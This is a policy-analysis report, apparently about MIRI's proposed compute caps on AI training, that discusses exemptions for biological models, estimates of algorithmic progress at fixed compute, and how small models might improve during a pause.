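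However, built-in knowledge does not apply to every problem. Antibodies mutate so quickly that they have no useful sequence alignments, and Latent Space argues that this is why a language model trained on very diverse proteins can beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. If that advantage extends to other problems, scientific models could come to depend more on scale.

Laboratory work takes time whatever the size of the model. EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein. Several of the first 96 designs glowed. One of these was very different from any natural protein, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins. The team had the model start from that dim protein and tested another 96 designs, several of which were about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins.

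Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports designs for viruses that infect bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Researchers tested 285 designs, and 16 worked.

This last project needed very little new training. The team fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of genomes similar to that of a virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA. Training the largest Evo 2 once through 10,000 such genomes would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10²³ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for post-training. Evo 2 is open, so this kind of work could continue during a pause even though nobody could legally train the largest version again.

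### Should scientific models be exempt?

The value of an exemption depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, an exemption would do little for now, because every model in the table would already be legal. Under a cap of 10²³ FLOP, it would allow the language model behind ESMFold2. Under MIRI's cap, which already comes with a procedure for exempting safe activities, it would mainly allow larger successors to ESM3 and Evo 2. It would not make up for the scientific work that better general-purpose models might have done.

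A regulator would also need a way to tell a scientific model from a general one. The United States tried a definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP on "primarily biological sequence data". The threshold for other models was 10²⁶ FLOP, so the order regulated biological models more strictly than general ones rather than exempting them.

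The word "primarily" would create a large loophole in an exemption. Suppose a company used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on 51% DNA and 49% text and code. The model would count as primarily biological, but the company would have used 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on text and code, almost 50 times MIRI's cap. A safer rule would apply the ordinary cap to the compute used on text and code, and exempt only the rest. Inspectors would have to examine the training data to enforce this rule, but MIRI's draft already gives them access to the data for runs above 10²² FLOP.

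Some models would still be hard to classify. Epoch AI's database puts frontier chat models and biology models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category. Training on DNA alone can also produce abilities that researchers associated with human language. Breslow and colleagues, in work described by Arc Institute, found that Evo 2 can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and does so better than Qwen3 language models of similar size. This is a reason to test exempted models as well as inspect their data, though it does not make Evo 2 a general-purpose assistant.

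Large exempted runs could also help developers improve general-purpose AI. A company that trained a genome model with 10²⁶ FLOP would learn how to run a huge cluster reliably and might discover better architectures or training methods. Some of that knowledge would carry over to chat models. MIRI's draft restricts research into more efficient training for this reason, and an exemption would have to keep that restriction.

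Weather models are the easiest to exempt, since they take in and produce physical measurements and need no text. They are also so small that they hardly need an exemption. The case for an exemption is strongest in biology, where the largest models are already at the cap, but biology also has the most serious potential for misuse.

### Misuse of biological models

A model that helps researchers design a medicine could also help someone design a toxin or make a virus more dangerous. Epoch AI found documented safeguards against such misuse for only 1.4% of the biology models that were not frontier language models, compared with 95% of the frontier language models.

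Arc Institute was one of the exceptions. It trained Evo 2 on data that excluded viruses infecting humans, other animals and plants. Brixi and colleagues then found that the model could not predict the effects of mutations in human viruses, and that the proteins it generated for those viruses were effectively random. They warn that further training could undo this protection. A compute cap probably wouldn't prevent that, because fine-tuning takes little compute.

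Biohub evaluated its models for misuse before releasing them. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, its online platform also detects and restricts work on dangerous pathogens and toxins. But anyone can download the models and run them without the platform.

Training compute is a poor measure of these risks. Epoch AI suggests that compute may matter even less for dangerous biological abilities than for useful ones. The 10²³ FLOP threshold in the American order would have covered the largest ESMC model but not AlphaFold 3 or the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, and this difference has little to do with how dangerous each model is. Keeping biology under a general compute cap would therefore block a few very large models but do little about the many small ones. Rules on access to data about dangerous viruses and on testing before release would address the danger more directly and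 could apply to models of any size.

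## How fast do models improve at a fixed amount of training compute?

In recent years, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has probably fallen by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. Published estimates vary more widely, from about 1.6 to 60. The lowest come from small pre-training experiments, and the highest from the benchmark scores of released models, which also benefit from reasoning training and distillation from stronger models.

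### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure improvements in training methods by how much compute they save. Suppose an old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only C / f(C). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) calls f(C) the compute-equivalent gain. This gain can depend on C, because some methods save a larger fraction of compute in large runs than in small ones.

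For example, suppose one developer reaches a certain test score with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 18 months later another reaches the same score with 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain is 8, and the yearly rate is:

*yearly rate = gain^(12 / months) = 8^(12/18) = 4*

A rate of 4x a year means that developers need a quarter as much compute each year for the same result.

This formula can give absurd results over short periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 200 million times, in a year. More likely, OpenAI was already using compute more efficiently than xAI.

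### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level of performance that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the yearly improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute.

Catch-up is easier to measure, since it requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a very large model with outdated methods, which hardly anyone does. Catch-up can also be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can often train on the leader's outputs. If a cap were well below the frozen frontier, most permitted general-purpose models would be catching up.

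Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models without reasoning training, released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, but methods mattered much more for weaker models. The training compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

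Part of that fall came from techniques that only some companies had. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed by 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3x a year.

### Estimates from released models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model relating prediction error to model size, training data and release date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a nearly 3x improvement each year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x.

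The study covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for the bias from this kind of assumption could cut the total estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses newer models. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into the single scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then fitted this equation, in which F is training compute:

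*capability = k × ln(F) + b*

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year. This result is sensitive to the slope, which was estimated from only twelve models. Using the slope from the Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20x a year, while using the slopes from the two older generations gives 4x and 5x.

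The researchers also tried a more direct method. Within a narrow band of capability, they picked out the models that had used less compute than any before them and fitted a line through those models. They did this for ten overlapping bands and got rates between 2x and 400x a year, with a median near 10x. They trust this method less because each line depends on few models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, mainly uses the direct method. Scher matched Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The median rate across score thresholds was 16x a year, with individual thresholds ranging from 2x to almost 30,000x. A mean weighted towards the thresholds with better data was 57x. Scher's overall estimate was 20x, with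 an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Scher checked the result against two models from the same developer. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model was more capable and took about a tenth as much compute to train, which works out to a reduction in training compute of about 40x a year. Reasoning explains some of the newer model's lead, but the two models were already about equally capable before post-training.

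### Estimates from controlled experiments

Experiments give much lower rates. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The models have about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and all contestants train on the same data.

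Gundlach used the contest to estimate progress since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and found that the compute needed fell by about 1.6x a year, or 30x in total. Better data and better use of it might add another factor of ten over the same period, which would raise the rate to about 2.2x a year. Even 1.6x may be slightly too high for larger models, because some of the winning techniques work only at the size of model used in the contest.

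Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the data as well. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public training recipe and data set. They trained models on combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, newer data gave a gain of 12x and newer recipes gave 3.7x. Together they gave about 15x, or 1.57x a year, which is much less than the 44x you would get by multiplying the two gains.

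| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data sets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57x |
| Gundlach | Contest records with the same data and model size | 1.6x |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress in models without reasoning | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | The most capable models, excluding distilled ones | 6x |
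| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Models of similar capability | 10x (median) |
| Scher | Models above the same score, including distilled ones | 16x (median), 57x (weighted mean) |

### Is 60x too high?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged Scher's result in an online exchange. Shah suspected that the result was due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field think that Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods. Later models would therefore look like breakthroughs in comparison.

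Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought this was still a large drop for removing two data points.

Missing models cause a related problem. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out because there was no reliable estimate of its compute. The trend line for that level therefore starts too high and falls too steeply.

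The choice of models matters this much because developers differ widely in efficiency at any given time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers of small models use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, the gap between unusually efficient and unusually inefficient models is about 41x. Comparing an inefficient model with an efficient one released soon after can therefore suggest years of progress.

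Shah also objected that newer models are more likely to have reasoning training, which saves training compute but uses more inference compute. Scher counts reasoning as algorithmic progress and argues that running costs matter little when assessing whether a model can do something dangerous. Shah replied that they do matter for economically useful tasks. Shah's view is more relevant to the value of training below the cap, because users have to pay for the extra tokens.

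Reasoning models also brought a large gain in a short time. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. A trend that includes this jump will overstate future progress unless developers keep finding improvements of the same size.

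Benchmark tuning is probably a smaller problem. Shah worried that developers train newer models more heavily for the tests, and that more test questions have leaked into training data. Ho and colleagues compared models' capability on benchmarks that leading developers report with their capability on benchmarks those developers don't report. Models did better on the reported benchmarks by 0.12 units, about a fifth of the frontier's yearly gain. The difference was not statistically significant, though it may be larger for small open models.

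Scher and Shah ended the exchange with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth, but thought that such a result would overstate real progress. Artificial Analysis has since made its index much harder, so the forecasts cannot be checked directly against current scores.

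### Data and distillation

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), before Patel and Han tested it. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge also sees signs that changes to the algorithms themselves, such as new optimisers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and workable reinforcement learning, have begun to contribute more.

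Gundlach is less convinced that the data itself improved so much, and attributes only about 2x to 4x to better quality over the whole period. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going through a small data set many times. It could have trained the model with much less compute by going through a larger set once, even with text of the same quality.

Filtering training data may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one has enough and needs more data than strict filtering leaves. If so, developers under a low cap would gain more from careful filtering than frontier developers do. Patel and Han did not test this at larger scales.

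Distillation can save even more compute. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Because compute totals leave out the compute used to train the teacher, the saving looks like an improvement in method.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. It also argues that three well-known estimates of 3x to 4x a year agree only by coincidence, because one concerns running models and the other two have separate flaws.

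Distillation does not seem to explain the whole difference between high and low estimates. Ho and colleagues found improvement of 6x a year in their main analysis, which excluded distilled models, and 5x when they included them. This is a weak test, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

### Does progress depend on scale?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Both are Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and Ho finds it hard to see how changes in design could account for such a large gain.

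*Algorithmic progress in language models* implied a total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT investigated which inventions had produced it.

The first experiments were ablations. Each one replaced a component of a small modern Transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. The experiments covered activation functions, optimisers, learning-rate schedules, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) and the way the model records word order. Most of the newer versions reduced the compute needed by less than 2x.

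The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch to Transformers from the older LSTM design, would give 21.7x, but the researchers measured a gain of only 7.9x when they tested the changes together. They then multiplied this by published estimates for improvements they had not tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better data and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was about 76x, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

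To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. To reach a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a lower error it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because a Transformer's error falls more steeply as compute grows.

Suppose the avoidable error is proportional to C^(−α) for LSTMs and C^(−β) for Transformers, where β is larger than α. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the Transformer's compute shows that its gain grows as:

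*f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)*

For instance, if α were 70% of β, the gain would double with every tenfold increase in compute, because 10^0.3 ≈ 2. But when the researchers compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several later improvements, the gain was about the same at every size they tested.

The researchers identified one other improvement that depends on scale, the switch to the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters. The earlier scaling rule put too much extra compute into parameters and too little into data. This made little difference in small runs but wasted more and more compute as runs grew.

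Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352x |
| Chinchilla ratio | 3.7x |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6x |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360x |

The first two changes together give a gain of about 1,309x. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where these two account for log(1,309) / log(3,360) ≈ 88% of the total. The total gain of 3,360x averages about 2.1x a year over eleven years. The remaining factor of 6.5 between 3,360x and 22,000x might come from better data or from many small improvements that the study missed.

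If this account is right, part of the measured progress came from growth in compute. Researchers who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP for a decade would have gained only about 20x from better algorithms, less than from cheaper hardware.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A developer held at 10²⁴ FLOP already has the Transformer and the Chinchilla ratio, so it would get no further gain from either.

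The evidence for this account is suggestive but thin. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Ho points out that the study used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about runs up to 100,000 times as large. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the slopes into larger errors in the results. An earlier version of the study, which Tadepalli (2026) quotes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, put the total at 6,930x, twice the current figure.

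The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they made the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller. Their work doesn't cover reasoning or anything else invented after 2023. Ho adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data contributed more than scale.

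### A range for 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP

None of the experiments comes near 10²³ FLOP, so the best evidence at that scale comes from released models. Ho and colleagues grouped models that used similar amounts of training compute and measured how quickly the best in each group improved. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability, with a median of 0.4, compared with 0.55 for the overall frontier. Each group contained only four to ten models, too few to show whether progress is faster at one end of the range.

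GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on this scale and 24 points apart on the ECI, so the median gain at fixed compute, 0.4 units a year, is about 9 ECI points. Based on the slope from the Llama models, tenfold more compute also adds about 9 points. The median gain is therefore equivalent to increasing training compute roughly 10x a year, and a rate of 3x a year is equivalent to about 4 points. These conversions are rough because the slope varies considerably between the three Llama generations.

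Progress at the frontier suggests a similar figure. The frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The extra compute would account for about 6 of those points. The other 8 would come from better methods and data, which is equivalent to increasing training compute about 8x a year.

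Comparing models trained with nearly the same compute helps to bound the rate of improvement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to an improvement of 2x to 5x a year.

The second comparison is between Phi-4 and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which both probably took slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3.5 came out fourteen months later and scores 14 points higher on the ECI. That gain is equivalent to nearly 40 times as much training compute, or about 22x a year. But only Qwen3.5 is a reasoning model. If reasoning was worth 10x, the remaining gain is nearly 4x, or about 3x a year.

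An estimate of 3x to 10x a year is therefore defensible for training runs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower end is more likely if the jump from reasoning was rare and much of the older progress depended on growing compute. The upper end would require regular advances in post-training and a supply of good teacher models.

Other researchers' estimates differ. Ho's best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses a range of 3x to 60x. Tadepalli's pooled estimate is 2.5x, but it mainly concerns the compute needed to run models rather than train them.

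A sustained rate of 60x looks too high for this purpose. It would add almost 16 ECI points a year with no increase in training compute, which is more than the frontier has gained per year while its training compute grew fivefold annually. Even the gain from Phi-4 to Qwen3.5, which included the arrival of reasoning, was only 12 points a year. All these rates come from a period when the frontier was still advancing, so they could fall during a pause.

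## Would that improvement continue once frontier training stopped?

Small models would probably keep improving during a pause, but by less each year. A cap on individual training runs would still allow nearly all the experiments researchers need. But it would end the growth in compute that made many past methods useful, and the supply of ever stronger models to learn from. Existing AI models could do some of the research, although METR's tests on a small training task found only modest gains.

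### Experiments

The original Transformer took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Each estimate is the total compute researchers used to train models for the paper that introduced the improvement.

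The table counts how many of the 36 stayed within various limits, based on Barnett's full list.

| Limit on total compute (FLOP) | Improvements developed within it | One that the limit above would have ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 of 36 | – |
| 10²² | 24 | 8-bit number formats for training |
| 10²³ | 29 | Llama 3's scaling laws |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | Chinchilla's scaling laws |

Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some needed a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s. But Barnett finds that about half of the 36 would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

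MIRI's cap applies to each run separately, so it is looser than any limit in the table. However, MIRI's draft restricts some of this research in other ways.

Experiments are getting larger, however. The compute per improvement has grown about 2.5x a year, excluding improvements that took almost no FLOP. If that continued, the median improvement would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks that caps near this level might then slow progress. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more chips. They also test methods at larger scales because they plan to use them in larger runs. If training above 10²⁴ FLOP were impossible, they wouldn't need to show that a method works above that scale.

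Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later work that checked whether a method still helped larger models. This missing compute could be substantial. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments. A cap on individual runs would leave most of that work legal, but a limit on a company's total compute would force it to choose which experiments to run.

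The list also leaves out post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained only 6. Barnett's figures therefore can't show how much compute it would take to discover another advance like reasoning. Copying such an advance is easier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

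### Growing training runs

Researchers usually assume that better methods help by the same factor at any scale. If C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, then:

*C = A × T*

Under this assumption, progress can continue indefinitely with T fixed. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative, in which methods help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them:

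*C = min(A, T) × T*

Suppose T is fixed at 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 20 adds nothing. A developer under a low cap could be at this limit from the start. If companies had already found methods good enough for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, further research would not improve runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. This prediction is too pessimistic for recent years, when models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP improved a lot.

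Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers a less extreme version, based on the MIT experiments with older and newer model designs. Those results imply that better pre-training methods made training 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, given the actual growth in training runs. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, training would have become 155 times as efficient, doubling in efficiency every 13 months instead of every seven.

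Most of the 155x comes from the one-off switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Extending Forethought's figures for that switch gives about 60x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which leaves 2.6x for everything else over eight years, or about 13% a year. These figures are based on prediction error, so they leave out gains from post-training.

Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a model makes 16 independent attempts at each problem. If it has a one in ten chance of succeeding on each attempt, it will solve about 81% of the problems at least once. If its chance is one in 10,000, it will solve about 0.2% of them and learn almost nothing from the rest. Forethought cites several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models levelled off far below the results for larger ones, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

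Data filtering may be an exception. Patel and Han suggest that it helps small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a paper that supports this and found that filtering becomes counterproductive when there is enough compute.

### How quickly would progress slow?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the connection between compute and progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency, A, which improves through experiments:

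*yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ determines how much additional experiments help. The higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, so does A. If E stops growing, A still increases, but by a smaller percentage each year.

For illustration, suppose that efficiency had been tripling each year when compute for experiments stopped growing. If A starts at 1 and t is the number of years since then, the equation gives:

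*A^β = 1 + 1.1 × β × t*

The table shows the total gain in efficiency for two values of β.

| Years since compute stopped growing | Old trend continues | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.4x | 2.1x |
| 2 | 9x | 4.4x | 3.2x |
| 5 | 243x | 14x | 6.5x |

In the fifth year, efficiency would improve by only 20% to 37%. Small models would still get better, but a forecast based on the old rate would be far too high.

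A cap on individual runs might not stop E from growing, because companies could use the chips from their frontier runs for thousands of smaller experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research inputs have each been growing about threefold a year, which suggests that λ and β are about equal. In that case, if compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate while training runs stopped growing, the time horizon would grow about half as fast as before. But companies might not pay for that much research if they couldn't use the results to build a better flagship model.

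The evidence for this model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the model predicts, though the gains seemed to flatten slightly for the largest language models. The model also assumes that compute is the only constraint on research, so it leaves out any extra progress from human or AI researchers.

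### Research aimed at small runs

Past research may have favoured methods suited to large runs because those were the runs companies were planning. A method that helped only at 10²⁴ FLOP would have been little use to a company about to train at 10²⁶. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting limit on compute would redirect research towards methods that make better use of small runs, as already happens to some extent in universities. Economists call this directed technical change. Barnett also expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

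Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the hardware and the target stay fixed, cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under a minute and a half in March 2026, a 31x improvement. By METR's classification, techniques taken directly from other research contributed 6.7x, adaptations contributed 3.0x, and new inventions contributed 1.6x. The contestants' progress therefore depended heavily on ideas from elsewhere, including from researchers working on larger models.

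However, the contestants kept making progress after they had used up the obvious ideas to borrow. Two leading contestants told METR how long some of their records had taken, which works out to about 14 hours for each 1% improvement. METR found no clear rise in the effort needed for each improvement as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If this were true of AI research in general, β would be close to zero and progress at a fixed scale would hardly slow down. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

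Companies with relatively little compute have also found important methods. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory a model uses for long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But Epoch AI points out that companies with a lot of compute produced modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It expects such companies to keep finding new methods faster than those with less compute, partly because they can pay for the best researchers.

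This comparison probably understates how much research on small models could achieve during a pause. The cap would also apply to researchers at OpenAI and Google, so many of them could turn to small models for the first time. But their work on small models would have to compete for funding with work on making the existing large models cheaper and more useful.

### Teacher models

Small models have improved partly because the models they learn from have improved. The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to train Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. AIME and MATH are tests based on mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond is the graduate-level science test.

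| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (student) | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (student) | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (student) | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (student) | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Copying R1 more faithfully could raise the 32-billion-parameter student's science score by at most 9.4 points. If the teacher were instead GPT-5, which scores 85%, the student could gain up to 23 points. Each new frontier model raises this limit, and a pause would stop it from rising.

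The training itself takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, so training the largest student took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1% of MIRI's limit for post-training. A cap would hardly restrict this kind of distillation, but it would stop developers from training stronger teachers.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times as efficient across a broad range of abilities. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold gain. The gain is largely a one-off. A developer who starts using distillation might need only a quarter as much compute, but would not get the same reduction again the next year with the same teacher model.

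Some evidence suggests that followers depend on the leaders. In 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which a frontier company makes a breakthrough and others catch up by working out its methods and distilling its models. But a steady gap could also result from both groups' compute growing at similar rates, which is the explanation Epoch AI prefers. Ho and colleagues found similar rates with and without distilled models, which is weak evidence in the same direction.

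The effect of a fixed teacher would depend on the cap. In early 2026 the best model likely to fit under 10²⁴ FLOP was 14 ECI points behind the leader, so it still had a lot to learn from existing models. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the best permitted models would start much closer to their teachers in capability and would soon have little left to learn from them.

Developers could also get better training data from the same teacher by using more inference compute. Suppose a teacher solves a certain type of coding problem 30% of the time, and software can check the answers. With eight independent attempts, it would solve about 94% of these problems at least once. A student trained only on the correct solutions could learn to solve more than 30% on a single attempt. This works much less well for tasks such as legal advice, where software cannot easily tell which answer is best.

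Student models can also improve without a teacher model. Epoch AI relays Lambert's point that developing strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Developers could continue that training during a pause, within the limits on training compute.

A stronger model also helps other developers by showing what is possible. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. The team's model scored 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half as much compute to train. During a pause, developers would have no new frontier models to imitate. But AI companies would start the pause with many unpublished methods, and some of these would spread as researchers changed jobs or published their work.

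### Frozen models as researchers

Existing AI models could help design better small models throughout a pause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI already speeds up AI research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

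The estimate is uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and it fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

METR's trials on the NanoGPT speedrun, published in July 2026, come closer to testing whether existing models can improve small ones. METR asked six AI models to beat a record from March without human help. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its own inference and experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the tests.

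METR estimates that human contestants need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The AI models found some improvements cheaply but soon ran out of ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the models' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt, but considered most of them minor adjustments that would be less useful for other models.

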